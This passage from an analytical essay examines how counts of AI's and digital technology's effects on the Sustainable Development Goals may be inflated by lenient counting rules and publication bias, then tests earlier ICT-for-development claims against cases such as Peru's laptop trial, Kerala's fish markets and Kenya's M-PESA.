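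The environmental marks also appear to rest on little evidence, judging by which Goals people work on and use AI for. Wait and Panda describe an analysis by the computer engineer Junaid Qadir and colleagues, in which more than half of the sources on AI and the Goals concerned industry and innovation (Goal 9). Fewer than 5% focused on gender equality, water, oceans or life on land. Under the one-study rule, however, a few papers spread across a Goal's targets can earn it a perfect score.

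*Artificial Intelligence use cases adopted by people and their impact on achieving sustainable development goals*, a 2026 systematic review, linked 44.4% of the adopted uses it examined directly to Goal 9 and 27.2% to health, but only 0.6% to oceans. It linked none directly to poverty, gender equality, water, energy or life on land, whereas the AI study had marked all the targets on poverty, water and energy as helped by AI.

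The review counts only direct effects, which probably explains most of its conflict with Nahar's forecast for poverty. If AI raises incomes by making companies more productive, the simulation can show less poverty while the review records another use of AI in industry. Indirect effects are a weaker defence of the AI study's marks for water and land, because Nahar's model includes them and still predicts little effect on land.

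### Technology or rules?

Some of the disagreements come from the rules alone. AI's score for harm falls from 35% to 23% to 19% only because the weights change; the technology and the evidence stay the same. The Delphi study has no negative targets in its final round partly because each expert had to give one score for help and harm together, so a large benefit could cancel a large harm. UNDP and ITU claim that digital technologies directly benefit 70% of the targets, which is lower than the figure for AI. AI is a digital technology, so digital technologies as a whole cannot help fewer targets than AI does. The word "directly", or some other difference in the rules, must explain the gap.

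The differences between AI and robots that are most likely to be real come from robots having bodies. Software can't clear a landmine or carry blood to a remote clinic unless a machine does the physical work, and it doesn't leave broken motors as waste. These differences are clear from how the technologies work, so no percentage is needed to establish them.

The 22-point gap in help may arise because robots are expensive and slow to reach the market, or because the robotics team graded prototypes more harshly. A single team would have to score both technologies under the same rules to show how much each cause contributes. The similar harm scores are just as hard to interpret, because stricter grading could have lowered a more harmful technology's score to match the other's.

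Agreement between these assessments also counts for less than it would between independent ones. Haidegger and colleagues, who assessed robotics, call the AI study a "role model" and took from it both the letter grades and the rule of using the highest grade. If that rule favours well-studied targets, it does so in both assessments, which might be why both put the environment first. The robotics team had a stake in the result. Its policy recommendations include emphasising the positive impact of technology and avoiding "hard regulation" that would inhibit innovation.

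The survey and the Delphi study used other methods, but both papers cite the earlier counts of 134 and 59 targets. Ametepey and colleagues treated the 79% as a benchmark and took their similar figure as support. Researchers who expect a figure near 80% have less reason to look for mistakes when they get one. Nahar's simulation is a more useful check because it does not depend on the same grading method. Its forecast for oceans and land deserves more weight than the Delphi panel's high scores.

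## How far does publication bias tilt the counts?

Apart from Nahar's simulation, these assessments all rely on published research or on experts who have read it. If that research is biased towards reporting benefits, the assessments will be too, and comparing them with one another won't reveal the bias.

Publication bias is the distortion that arises when researchers and journals publish some results more readily than others. It can happen without dishonesty. A team that tests an app for raising crop yields and sees no effect may start a new project instead of spending months writing up the failure. Another team may analyse its data in five ways and report only the one that gave a clear result, a practice known as p-hacking. An editor with room for one more article may choose a study that found an effect over one that didn't.

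### False positives and the one-study rule

Suppose an AI application does nothing at all, and each study of it has a 5% chance of a false positive, the usual threshold for statistical significance. If *n* teams study it independently:

chance of at least one false positive = 1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

The last column of the table applies this to the whole list of 169 targets, with the same number of studies for each.

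| Studies per target | Chance of at least one false positive | Targets marked as helped, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 8 |
| 5 | 23% | 38 |
| 20 | 64% | 108 |
| 31 | 80% | 135 |
| 50 | 92% | 156 |

With 31 studies per target, a useless technology would appear to help about as many targets as AI did in the 2020 count. This doesn't mean AI is useless, and many of the studies behind the 134 marks are demonstrations without significance tests. But under the one-study rule, the total grows with the literature even if the technology doesn't work. The size of this effect depends on how many studies researchers have run, which is usually far more than the team cites.

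A false-positive rate of 5% is also optimistic, because it assumes that each team runs a single test without p-hacking. If p-hacking raises the rate to 20%, ten studies have an 89% chance of producing at least one false positive, compared with 40% at the 5% rate.

Leaving null results unpublished does not directly change a count that marks a target whenever at least one study reports an effect. If 20 teams test a useless app and one publishes a false positive, the target is marked whether or not the other 19 publish.

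Publication bias still matters, partly because coders have limited time. If journals accept every positive result and one null result in ten, about a third of the published studies of the useless app will be positive. A coder who reads five of them will find at least one positive study 88% of the time, compared with 23% if journals published every result.

Publication bias can also hide harms that would otherwise have been counted. Chance alone would produce false harms as often as false benefits, so it can't explain why the 2020 team found that AI helped 134 targets and hindered only 59. That gap must come from AI's real effects or from people's choices about what to study, publish and read.

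### The warning in the 2020 article

Vinuesa and colleagues warned that self-interest favours positive results, that harms may take longer to study, and that few established methods exist for studying them. They considered the bias towards positive results "particularly apparent" in the environmental Goals, the group in which they had marked the largest share of targets as helped.

Their example is target 14.5, on conserving coastal and marine areas. A machine-learning program can choose the best set of areas for a conservation network, for the parameters its users select. But the team wrote that even if the choice is mathematically optimal, only further research could assess its long-term effects on equity and fairness. For instance, the program might choose the only place where a village can fish. Researchers would have to follow the village for years to measure the effects, which takes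 longer than testing the program on a computer.

This is a gap in research rather than publication bias, because nobody has suppressed a study of the village, but it affects the count in the same way. The team also expected funding to go to the most profitable AI projects, which would leave some Goals with little research of either kind.

Weighting the targets by quality of evidence increases the tilt that the team had warned about. The team counted 2.3 helped targets for every hindered one without the weights, and 3.1 with them. In the environment group, the ratio rises from about 3 to about 7. One would expect this if harms are harder to study, because the published evidence on them would be weaker.

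### How to detect missing studies

Researchers can look for signs that some studies went unpublished. The usual first step is a funnel plot, a chart with one dot for each published estimate. The horizontal axis shows the size of the estimated effect. The vertical axis shows the estimate's precision, which depends on the standard error, a measure of how far chance is likely to have moved the estimate.

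In a funnel plot, large, precise studies should cluster near the top, close to the true effect. Small studies should scatter widely on both sides of it at the bottom, so the dots form an upside-down funnel. If researchers have left disappointing small studies unpublished, one of the lower corners will be empty.

Publication bias affects small studies most because an estimate normally has to be about twice its standard error to be significant. A study with a standard error of 0.02 needs an estimate of about 0.04, but one with a standard error of 0.20 needs about 0.40. If journals accept only significant results, the small studies they publish will all report large effects, whatever the size of the true effect.

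A regression can test for this pattern. The precision-effect test (PET) fits a straight line through the estimates, giving more weight to the precise ones:

reported effect = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × standard error

If *b*₁ is clearly above zero, less precise studies report larger effects, which is a warning sign of bias. *b*₀ is the effect the line predicts for a perfectly precise study. Suppose studies with a standard error of 0.1 report an average effect of 0.25, and studies with a standard error of 0.2 report 0.40. The line rises by 0.15 for each 0.1 of standard error, so *b*₀ is 0.10. The simple average of the two groups is 0.325, more than three times *b*₀.

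PET tends to correct too much when the effect is real, because large studies of a real effect will be significant even without selection. The precision-effect estimate with standard error (PEESE) therefore uses the square of the standard error, which makes the correction shrink faster as studies become more precise. In the example, PEESE gives an effect of 0.20, twice the PET figure. Researchers commonly use PET to test for an effect and, if they find one, PEESE to estimate its size.

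Both methods can mislead. Small trials may report larger effects because, for example, they supervise participants more closely. Both methods also need estimates of the same kind of effect, with standard errors, but the satellite study behind AI's mark on poverty doesn't estimate how much poverty fell. Nobody could draw a funnel plot for the 134 marks, so the best evidence comes from subjects with many comparable published estimates.

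### Information technology and economic growth

Economists have long expected computers and telephones to speed up growth, so they have a reason to distrust, and perhaps not report, results that show otherwise. Stanley, Doucouliagos and Steel (2018), in *Does ICT Generate Economic Growth?*, combined 466 estimates from 59 studies of information and communication technology (ICT). After correcting for bias, they concluded that ICT had contributed to growth on average, but they found little evidence that the Internet had.

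Stanley, Doucouliagos and Steel's 2015 working paper gives detailed figures for an earlier set of 415 estimates. The estimates are partial correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely a technology and growth are associated when other factors stay constant. Before correction, the average for all ICT was 0.195.

| Technology | Estimates | After PET | After PEESE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
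| All ICT | 415 | 0.109 | 0.175 |
| Landlines | 120 | 0.117 | 0.145 |
| Mobile phones | 55 | 0.277 | 0.328 |
| Computers | 48 | 0.596 | 0.510 |
| Internet | 112 | −0.011 | 0.069 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for. ICT therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in growth that other factors leave unexplained if we use the uncorrected figure, and about 1% if we use the PET figure.

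Evidence of selection was much stronger for the Internet than for the other technologies. An Internet study with a standard error of 0.1 typically reported a correlation 0.33 higher than a perfectly precise study would have. The high figure for computers comes from only six studies, and the benefit seemed to go to rich countries.

Doucouliagos and Stanley later wrote in *The internet has done a lot but so far little*, an article in The Conversation, that the Internet had done "next to nothing for economic growth". This is a little too strong, because the PEESE estimate is small but clearly above zero, and some of their regressions showed a benefit in developing countries, although others didn't.

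In the working paper, the signs of selection were stronger in studies with telecommunications in the title or abstract, which are the studies that a coder's keyword search for a target-by-target assessment is most likely to find. The team also excluded a 2009 study by Sridhar and Sridhar of telecommunications in developing countries because its results were implausibly strong, with test statistics up to 100 times larger than in any other study. Eight of its ten estimates would each have moved the overall average by more than 14 standard errors. Under the one-study rule, a coder could mark a target on economic growth as helped because of that study alone.

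Besides publication bias, the estimates had a modelling problem. Half of them came from models that ignored the tendency of poorer countries to catch up with richer ones, and the correlations from these models were about 0.12 higher than the rest.

In research on productivity, Polák (2017), in *The productivity paradox*, also found strong publication bias across more than 800 estimates from over 70 studies. After correction, the elasticity of output with respect to ICT was 0.3%, meaning that 10% more ICT is associated with about 0.03% more output. This was less than a tenth of the figure in a meta-analysis from about ten years earlier. But Polák's analysis also included many newer studies, so the correction for bias doesn't account for the whole difference.

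### Weak baselines in machine-learning research

A researcher can also get a positive result by choosing an easy comparison. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews research that uses machine learning to solve equations for fluid flow and related problems. Scientists already have good numerical methods for these equations, so the main attraction of machine learning is speed.

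McGreivy and Hakim found 82 articles that compared machine learning with standard methods on speed or computation required. In 76 of them, the researchers claimed that machine learning did better, and in only four that it did worse. A fair comparison has to use an efficient standard method and hold either accuracy or running time equal, since a standard method also runs faster if it can be less accurate. Of the 76 favourable articles, 60 (79%) broke at least one of these rules.

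The two researchers repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method outperformed machine learning in seven. In the most-cited article, machine learning's speed advantage fell from a factor of about 1,000 to a factor of 7. Another program went from 24 times faster than the standard method to 10 times slower.

They also looked for selective reporting in articles on physics-informed neural networks, a popular method that researchers know to be slower than standard methods at solving such equations. In a random sample of 60 of these articles, only seven gave the speed comparison at all, five of them in the abstract. Of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform standard methods, 61 said so in the abstract.

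McGreivy and Hakim judged for themselves whether the comparisons were fair, and they describe their findings on reporting as evidence rather than proof. Their search ended in April 2023, so their findings show how researchers reported results then, not what AI can do with these equations today. But the 2020 count drew on research from roughly the same period, and a coder without training in fluid mechanics would have been unlikely to spot a weak baseline.

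Data leakage, another source of false success, occurs when information from the test data gets into the data that a program learns from, making the program look more accurate than it will be on new cases. McGreivy and Hakim cite a 2023 compilation by Kapoor and Narayanan of evidence that leakage and other problems affected 294 articles across 17 fields. Grading studies by the sophistication of their tools, as the 2020 team did, offers little protection, because even a very sophisticated program can learn from leaked data.

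### AI's effects after correction

Since 2025, researchers have had enough studies of generative AI to test for the same bias. Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, collected results from 45 studies of people doing real work tasks with and without AI. The size of the benefit depends heavily on how one reads them:

| Method | Gain in productivity |
| --- | --- |
| Average of the figures in 20 abstracts | about 33% |
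| Simple average of 1,161 estimates | 26.2% |
| Weighted average, allowing for links between estimates from one study | 16.7% |
| Same, after PET | 7.4% |
| Same, after PEESE | 16.7% |

Coupé and Wu prefer 17%, following the usual practice of moving to PEESE once PET has shown a real effect. However, the PET model fits the data better by the measure they used to choose between ways of weighting the studies. A gain between 7% and 17% seems a fair reading. Both figures are well below what someone who reads only abstracts would expect.

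In education, tests for publication bias have given conflicting results. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, by Bartoš and colleagues, re-examined 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses, most of which had reported significant benefits, and found strong evidence of severe publication bias and extreme differences between studies. The National Education Policy Center took this to mean that the usual claims about AI and learning are seriously misleading.

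*LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a continually updated meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics, found weak evidence against publication bias but puts the probability that bias is present at 27%. Its adjusted effect is large, at 0.50 standard deviations, but the interval runs from 0.00 to 0.72. For programming, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found no sign of bias in the results on learning. However, the average effect ranged from 0.06 to 0.21 when one study at a time was left out, which suggests that the analysis includes few studies, and funnel tests often miss bias when there are few studies.

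These findings may all be right, since Bartoš and colleagues covered many more subjects and kinds of AI. Poor comparisons could also inflate results without showing up in a funnel plot. *The problem with evidence production on AI in education* (Williamson, 2026) criticises studies whose control groups aren't comparable, and discusses the retraction of a high-profile paper on ChatGPT. Retractions are a particular problem for the one-study rule, because somebody has to check for them and remove any mark that depends on a single retracted paper.

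### Subjects that few researchers study

Some results are missing because nobody has looked for them. *Existing gaps in understanding Sustainable Development Goals interactions* (Khot, Warchold and Pradhan, 2025) reviewed 272 articles on how the Goals affect one another. Among the national and local studies, 31 covered China and only 18 covered low-income countries (11 countries in all).

Coverage of the Goals was also uneven. Khot and colleagues set aside the 156 articles that dealt with all 17 Goals and counted how many of the remaining 116 covered each one.

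| Goal | Articles |
| --- | --- |
| 6, water and sanitation | 81 |
| 2, hunger | 80 |
| 15, life on land | 79 |
| 10, inequality | 41 |
| 5, gender equality | 40 |
| 16, peace and institutions | 31 |
| 17, partnership | 17 |

Institutions rank near the bottom, although effective institutions had the most influence on the other targets in the Swedish matrix. Khot and colleagues think funders prefer Goals with clearer economic returns, and governments find questions of power and rights sensitive. Goals that raise such questions are also hard to represent in computer models.

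The review covers only English-language journal articles, so it may miss reports by local governments and organisations in poorer countries. It also isn't about technology. Research on AI has a different pattern, with very little on water, although both bodies of research neglect gender equality.

Missing research lowers both totals, but it probably leaves out more harms than benefits, because some of the most serious concerns about AI, including discrimination, surveillance and the abuse of power, fall under the neglected Goals. Vinuesa and colleagues noted too little research on how algorithms affect discrimination against women and minorities, and limited understanding of AI's effects on institutions.

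### Fields that overstate harm

Publication bias can also favour bad news. Many economists expect a minimum wage to destroy jobs, so a study that finds no job losses may look like a mistake. *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025) describes a 2009 meta-analysis in which Doucouliagos and Stanley found severe bias towards results showing job losses. After they corrected for it, the average effect was indistinguishable from zero.

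*Identification of and correction for publication bias* (2017) reaches a more cautious conclusion from a different set of minimum-wage studies. Its estimates also suggest that studies showing job losses were more likely to be published, but they don't rule out that results had no effect on publication. A small loss of jobs remains after correction.

Research on technology has a version of this problem. According to *Technology and jobs* (2022), 13 of the studies that tested whether robots replace workers, or 87%, found that they do. But robots can also create jobs, and of all the robot studies in the review, 36% supported a net gain in employment and only 21% supported a net loss. A coder could use any of the 13 to mark an employment target as hindered, even if total employment rose. Public concern about automation may therefore have inflated the harm count for jobs, where Vinuesa's team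 thought the evidence of harm was unusually extensive.

Estimates of some other harms change little after correction for publication bias. In *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning*, Luskova, Buliskeria and colleagues (2026) re-examined 291 estimates of how much pupils fell behind during the pandemic. The average loss was 0.14 standard deviations before correction. With the correction methods they trust most, it was about 0.12, or roughly 30% of a school year.

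PEESE gave a loss of 0.245 in the same data, larger than the uncorrected estimate. Luskova and colleagues advise caution with this figure because converting test scores to standard deviations can itself link the size of an effect to its standard error, which is the pattern that PEESE treats as bias. The same problem could affect studies of AI tutors. In a deliberately extreme test, the researchers excluded every study that had found a significant loss, and the remaining estimates averaged a gain of 0.021.

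So researchers can exaggerate harms when they expect them or when the public is worried about them. But for most of the 169 targets, the people who publish on AI also build or apply it, and they have more to gain from a success. On this evidence, the counts probably tilt towards benefits, with employment the most likely exception.

Nobody can say how many of the 134 marks would survive a correction for publication bias. Where researchers have made such corrections, the estimated benefits of ICT and AI have usually shrunk without disappearing, which suggests that most marks on well-studied subjects such as productivity would survive. Marks on subjects such as desertification are much less certain, because there are no comparable estimates to correct. The count of 59 is probably more distorted, since a harm that nobody has studied can't be counted.

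## What became of the claims that ICT would drive development?

Where a mark has too few comparable studies to correct for publication bias, another way to test it is to wait. Around 2000, governments, donors and companies claimed that computers, phones and the internet would reduce poverty and improve lives in poorer countries. The effort to use them for this purpose is known as ICT for development. The claims were much like those now made about AI, and enough time has passed to check them.

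### The promises of 2000 and 2003

The Millennium Development Goals (MDGs), which preceded the SDGs, were eight goals with a deadline of 2015. In the Millennium Declaration of 2000, UN members promised to make the benefits of new technologies, especially ICT, available to everyone, and this promise became a target under the goal on global partnership. According to ITU's *Conclusions and way forward* (2014), fewer than 400 million of the world's six billion people used the internet in 2000, and one person in three had never made a phone call.

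The UN then held a World Summit on the Information Society, in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. In Geneva, governments agreed on ten targets for 2015, which ITU's *Plan of Action* (2003) lists. Eight were about access: connecting villages, schools, research centres, libraries and museums, hospitals, and government departments; bringing everyone within range of radio and television; and bringing ICT within reach of "more than half the world's inhabitants". The other two were about school curricula and the use of all languages online.

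None of the ten targets covered income, health or learning. Governments expected connection to improve these. On a background page for the summit, ITU stated flatly that ICT reduces poverty, because it lowers the cost of doing business, joins local markets to global ones and makes people's skills more valuable. Press coverage was just as hopeful. The Mail & Guardian's *All villages can have Internet by 2015, experts say* (2003) reported that the plan had already succeeded in some of the most remote parts of the world.

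### The summit's matrix

In 2015, UN agencies linked the summit's work to the SDGs, which were about to replace the MDGs. The summit had divided its programme into 11 "action lines", such as infrastructure and cybersecurity, or 18 if the eight parts of the applications line are counted separately. ITU's *WSIS-SDG Matrix* shows which Goals and targets each line could serve.

The agency in charge of each line mapped that line, and the agencies "derived all possible linkages". This rule is even looser than the one-study rule, because a link needs only a rationale. The line on access to information is linked to all 17 Goals, and the line on cybersecurity is linked to target 7.1, on universal access to energy. The mapping does not score the strength of links and has no column for harm.

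ICT's contribution looks very different in the matrix depending on whether one counts Goals or targets. According to the matrix, ICT contributes to all 17 Goals, but the side of the flyer arranged by Goal names only 71 of the 169 targets, or 42%. Under the Goal on oceans, it names just one target, on research capacity, although the line on environmental applications is linked to that whole Goal.

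UNGIS (2015), the UN's group on the information society, said the matrix was meant to identify where ICT had the greatest potential. It can't do that if an action line is linked to everything. The matrix also gave each agency a chance to show that its work mattered to the new agenda, so agencies had little reason to leave cells empty.

An earlier list covered the MDGs in the same way. ITU's 2014 review reprints examples of how ICT contributes to each of the eight goals, taken from the Broadband Commission, a UN-backed body that promotes broadband. For gender equality, the examples include computers in India that served as an incentive to keep girls in school. For global partnership, the goal that included the technology target, the example is that companies had expanded the market for broadband and mobile phones, which counts the spread of ICT as a contribution of ICT.

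### Digital with Purpose

In 2019, the Global e-Sustainability Initiative (GeSI), an association of ICT companies, published its own assessment with the consulting firm Deloitte. People usually quote its finding that digital technologies "directly influence" 103 of the 169 targets, or 61%, and GeSI's *Key Messages* confirms this figure.

GeSI's *Digital With Purpose* covers seven technologies: digital access, faster internet, cloud computing, the internet of things, "cognitive" technology, digital reality and blockchain. According to Duncan (2019), writing for GeSI, the report draws on academics, international NGOs and more than 500 use cases. The report counts a target among the 103 if established examples of deployment give some insight into the technology's potential. This is stricter than accepting a prototype, but a deployed system can still have no effect on the target.

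"Influenced" also covers harm. Climate KIC (2019), which supported the report, points out that the report sets out negative impacts too, so it is a misreading to quote the 103 as a count of benefits.

Cognitive technology, one of the seven technologies GeSI assessed, is roughly what others call AI. Yet GeSI's total for all seven is lower than the 134 targets that Vinuesa and colleagues published for AI alone a few months later. Different counting rules must explain most of the gap, as with UNDP and ITU's figure of 70%.

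Unlike the AI study, GeSI estimated effect sizes. For 20 targets and their indicators, it forecast that the expected use of existing digital technologies would speed up progress by 22% on average and reduce downward trends by 23%. Suppose the share of births attended by skilled staff in some country would otherwise rise from 60% to 70% by 2030. With progress 22% faster, it would reach 72.2%. If the share would otherwise fall by ten percentage points, a 23% reduction would limit the fall to 7.7 points.

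These numbers are modest and much more informative than the 103. Someone could check them against the indicators after 2030, as others have checked the industry's carbon forecasts. But they cover only 12% of the targets, and an average over 20 targets gives little information about any one of them.

### Access achieved

The official review of the summit's targets came out in 2014. The table gives the results for seven of the ten.

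| Target for 2015 | Position at the time of the review |
| --- | --- |
| Connect villages | Mobile signal close to universal; rural internet access extremely low in developing countries with data |
| Connect schools | Nearly all online in developed countries; wide variation elsewhere |
| Connect libraries, museums, post offices and archives | Few data; in most of 19 countries, under 5% of archive items digitised |
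| Connect hospitals and health centres | Almost 80% of responding countries had connected at least three-quarters of their hospitals; 65% had done so for health centres |
| Connect government departments | Every central government online; income tax payable online in nearly 40% of countries |
| Radio and television for all | About 80% of households had a television, but 42% in Africa |
| ICT within reach of more than half of humanity | Nearly one mobile subscription per person; almost 40% of people online |

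Mobile phones spread faster than expected. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2016) puts the number of subscriptions at 2.2 billion in 2005 and 7.1 billion in 2015, though many people have more than one, so this doesn't mean everybody had a phone. Internet use also grew fast, from 6.5% of the world's population in 2000 to 43% in 2015, according to Engineering News' *ICT made massive strides in 15 years, but developing countries need more* (2015). Still, two-thirds of households in developing countries had no internet access at the 2015 deadline.

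The world easily met the summit's last target if ICT means phones, but missed it if ICT means the internet. At the 2003 summit, governments agreed only that ICT should be "within reach" of more than half the world's inhabitants, but the reviewers took the target to mean that people should also use it. They narrowed the target for government, dropping local departments. They had little choice but to interpret the targets, since they found them vague and statisticians didn't settle on 52 indicators until 2011. But if a target can be interpreted this differently, two teams could honestly reach opposite conclusions about whether a technology helped to achieve it.

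The review also contains a forecast that failed within a year or so. Almost 40% of people were online in 2013, and the reviewers expected the share to approach 50% by the end of 2014 if it kept growing by 3% a year. Even growth of three percentage points a year would have raised it only to about 43% by then, which was the actual share at the end of 2015.

The summit also did little to spread phones. Few policymakers knew about the targets until 2010, and nobody monitored them before then. Phones spread because people wanted them and companies built networks to sell them service.

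### Development achieved

After more than a decade of ICT for development, ITU concluded that "we still know very little" about its impact. Part of the reason is that the supply of technology, such as the number of connections, is easier to measure than its effects on growth or social policy. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, makes this point in its ten-year review, *Implementing WSIS Outcomes* (2015).

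The number of papers on ICT for development grew by an average of 39% a year between 1999 and 2008, according to a count by Richard Heeks, a professor at the University of Manchester, that ITU cites. That is roughly a twentyfold increase. But of 948 papers from 2000 to 2010 that another researcher analysed, only about half addressed an identifiable research question. The most common kind of question was descriptive, and the most common contribution was a list of best practices or lessons learnt. A coder using the one-study rule in 2010 could easily have filled a table from this literature.

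The better evidence was mixed even when the technology clearly worked. In education, the studies that ITU reviewed found that pupils without a computer at home did markedly worse in mathematics, but this may only be because they were poorer. Pupils with average computer use scored higher than heavy users. ITU found no consistent relationship between ICT in schools and attainment. On growth, ITU cited a World Bank estimate that a ten-percentage-point increase in broadband penetration adds 1.38 percentage points to annual growth in developing countries, but it also cited a critic who thought such benefits were exaggerated. The meta-analyses of ICT and growth found a small average effect after correction, which suggests that the critic was closer to the truth.

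### One Laptop per Child in Peru

Education provides a much cleaner test. One Laptop per Child aimed to give every pupil in poor countries a cheap, sturdy computer, at about $200 each. It ran in more than 40 countries, according to VoxDev's *One Laptop Per Child*. Its founders hoped that children would largely teach themselves, so they considered the laptops more important than lessons.

Peru's government chose at random which of 531 rural schools would receive the laptops, beginning in 2009. Richer or better-run schools were therefore no more likely to get them, so the schools that did not get laptops are a good guide to what would have happened without the programme. Any later difference between the two groups that is larger than chance would produce must be due to the programme.

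Julian Cristia and colleagues reported the first results in *Technology and Child Development* (2017), based on about 320 schools after 15 months. Schools in the programme had 1.18 computers per pupil, compared with 0.12 in the others, and the children used the laptops. The researchers found no effect on enrolment or on test scores in mathematics and language, but they did find some gains in general cognitive skills, such as solving visual puzzles.

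Many of the same researchers tracked the schools, and the children who had attended them, through 2019. This longer period addresses a reasonable objection from supporters, who could say that 15 months is a short time. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Do Children Benefit from Personal Laptops in the Long Run* charts the estimated effects on second-graders' mathematics and reading for each year from 2009 to 2016, so a benefit that took years to build up would have had time to appear.

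*Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) reports that a school laptop programme had no significant effect on schools' academic performance, with some evidence that pupils became less likely to move up a grade on time. Children who had been in the programme were no more likely to finish primary or secondary school or to enrol at university. They were better at using computers, but the early gains in cognitive skills had not lasted. Teachers had received some training, but their digital skills were no better and they made little use of the laptops in class.

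The abstract of *Laptops in the Long-Run* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports significant negative effects on completing primary and secondary school. In the 2025 version, the effects on completion were no longer significant, although the team, schools and programme were the same. A coder would have marked target 4.1, on completing school, as hindered after reading the 2024 version, but would have left it blank after reading the 2025 version.

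Either of them could have marked target 4.4, on skills for work, as helped. One of its indicators is the share of young people and adults with ICT skills, and the laptops improved those skills. So the trial supports a favourable mark for education, but on a narrower point than the laptops' buyers had in mind.

The null result applies to handing out laptops with little support, not to all educational software. VoxDev lists other experiments with null and negative effects, but reviews of the field also include successes, often with programs that pupils used in scheduled sessions. In a research brief, Cueto and colleagues recommend looking for ways to build technology into everyday teaching, perhaps with the help of AI. The AI tutor in Tennessee had a similar problem, since most pupils seldom used it.

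### Fish markets in Kerala

The most famous success comes from the sardine fishery in Kerala, in southern India. Fishermen there used to land their catch at the nearest beach and take whatever price they could get. At sea, they had no way to know whether another beach had more buyers. One morning in January 1997, eleven fishermen at Badagara beach threw their fish away for lack of buyers, while 27 buyers at markets within 15 kilometres would have taken them.

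In *The Digital Provide* (2007), the economist Robert Jensen described what happened when phones arrived. Mobile networks reached three parts of the coast at different times between 1997 and 2000, and Jensen had weekly data on prices and sales from 15 markets before, during and after the rollout. With a phone, a fisherman still at sea could call several markets and sail to the best one.

In each area, prices at different beaches moved close together soon after the phone network arrived, but they kept varying in areas that didn't have it yet. Fishermen had been wasting 5% to 8% of their catch, and this waste almost disappeared. Their profits rose by about 8%, and consumers paid about 4% less. It is hard to attribute these changes to anything but the phones, because the network reached the three areas at different times, whereas a change in the weather or the economy would have affected them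 all at once.

Jensen's study is a much stronger basis for a mark than a satellite map, because he measured the outcome, had a comparison group and could explain the mechanism. But the result depended on local conditions. Sardines spoil within hours, the markets were a short sail apart and the fishermen were free to choose among them. Janaki Srinivasan and Jenna Burrell went back to Kerala and argued in *Revisiting the Fishers of Kerala, India* (2013) that Jensen's account does not fit all of the state's fishers, whose boats, markets and ties to buyers vary.

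Marcel Fafchamps and Bart Minten tested a related idea with farmers in *Impact of SMS-Based Agricultural Information on Indian Farmers* (2012). In a randomised trial across 100 villages in the state of Maharashtra, they offered a text-message service with crop prices and weather forecasts. On average, the service had no significant effect on the prices farmers received. Market information by phone raised incomes for the sardine fishermen but, as far as anyone could tell, not for these farmers.

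### Mobile money in Kenya

M-PESA, which the phone company Safaricom launched in Kenya in 2007, lets people send money by text message. A customer hands cash to an agent, often a shopkeeper, who credits the customer's phone account. The customer can then send the money to a relative, who withdraws it from another agent. It works on the simplest phones, without the internet.

In *The Long-Run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money* (2016), Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated that access to M-PESA had lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of all households in Kenya, out of poverty. They surveyed households several times between 2008 and 2014 and compared those that gained many M-PESA agents nearby in the early years with those that gained few. Consumption rose more in the first group, particularly in households headed by women. Many women had moved from farming into business. These changes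 probably occurred because families could save more safely and get help quickly after a bad harvest or an illness.

Two percent is a great deal for one commercial service, although about 36% of Kenyans were still below the national poverty line in 2015–16. UNCTAD had listed mobile money among the innovations that contributed to the MDGs before this estimate existed, in the May 2015 foreword to the ten-year review.

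In *Is Fin-Tech the New Panacea for Poverty Alleviation and Local Development?* (2019), Milford Bateman, Maren Duvendack and Nicholas Loubere argued that the study ignored the businesses that new ones displace, the debts people run up through their phones and the profits that leave Kenya for foreign shareholders. They also doubted that the study had shown cause and effect.

The doubt about causation has some merit, because Safaricom's agents did not choose their locations at random, and the places they chose may have been about to prosper anyway. Suri and Jack had tried to address this by comparing changes in the same households and checking that places that later gained agents had not already been doing better, but such checks can't rule out every difference.

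The objection about displaced businesses is weaker than it looks, because Suri and Jack measured household consumption rather than the number of businesses that opened. If a new stall had ruined the one next to it, the loss would appear in their figures, though losses further away would not. Debt is a more serious problem, since a family that borrows to buy food looks better off until it has to repay, and loans through M-PESA had become widely available by 2014. The complaint about profits is fair, but it concerns how Kenya shares the gains rather than whether poor households had any.

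The best answer to the critics is a randomised experiment in Bangladesh, which Jean Lee and colleagues report in *Poverty and Migration in the Digital Age* (2021). They studied poor rural households and relatives who had moved to the capital, and taught some of these families to use mobile banking. After a year, migrants who actively used it sent home more money, rural consumption had risen by 7.5% and extreme poverty had fallen. The rural families also borrowed less, which goes against the idea that debt explains the gains. But the migrants reported worse health, perhaps because they were working longer hours to send the money.

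The experiment makes it very likely that mobile money can reduce poverty, though it doesn't prove that the Kenyan figure of 194,000 is right. It also revealed a downside that most coders would not have thought to look for.

### How many projects failed?

M-PESA and the phones in Kerala were commercial services that people chose to pay for. Projects run by governments and donors had a worse record. Heeks estimated in *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail* (2003) that 35% of e-government projects in developing and transitional countries were total failures, 50% partial failures and 15% successes.

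A project was a total failure if nobody ever put the system into use or its users abandoned it at once. It was a partial failure if it missed major goals or had significant unwanted results. It was a success only if it satisfied most of the groups involved without serious side effects. By this standard, a tax system that doubled revenue but put hundreds of clerks out of work might be a partial failure.

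People have quoted these percentages for two decades, often without the caveats. Heeks offered them as rough estimates based on earlier surveys and a modest collection of case reports, and the cases were not a random sample of projects. Even a random sample of modest size would leave a wide margin of error. If 6 of 40 randomly chosen projects succeeded, the sample's success rate would be 15%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 29%. Researchers may also prefer to write about spectacular failures and agencies about their own successes, and nobody knows which tendency is stronger. ITU seems right to leave out the percentages when it cites Heeks for the "ample evidence" that many projects fail or underperform.

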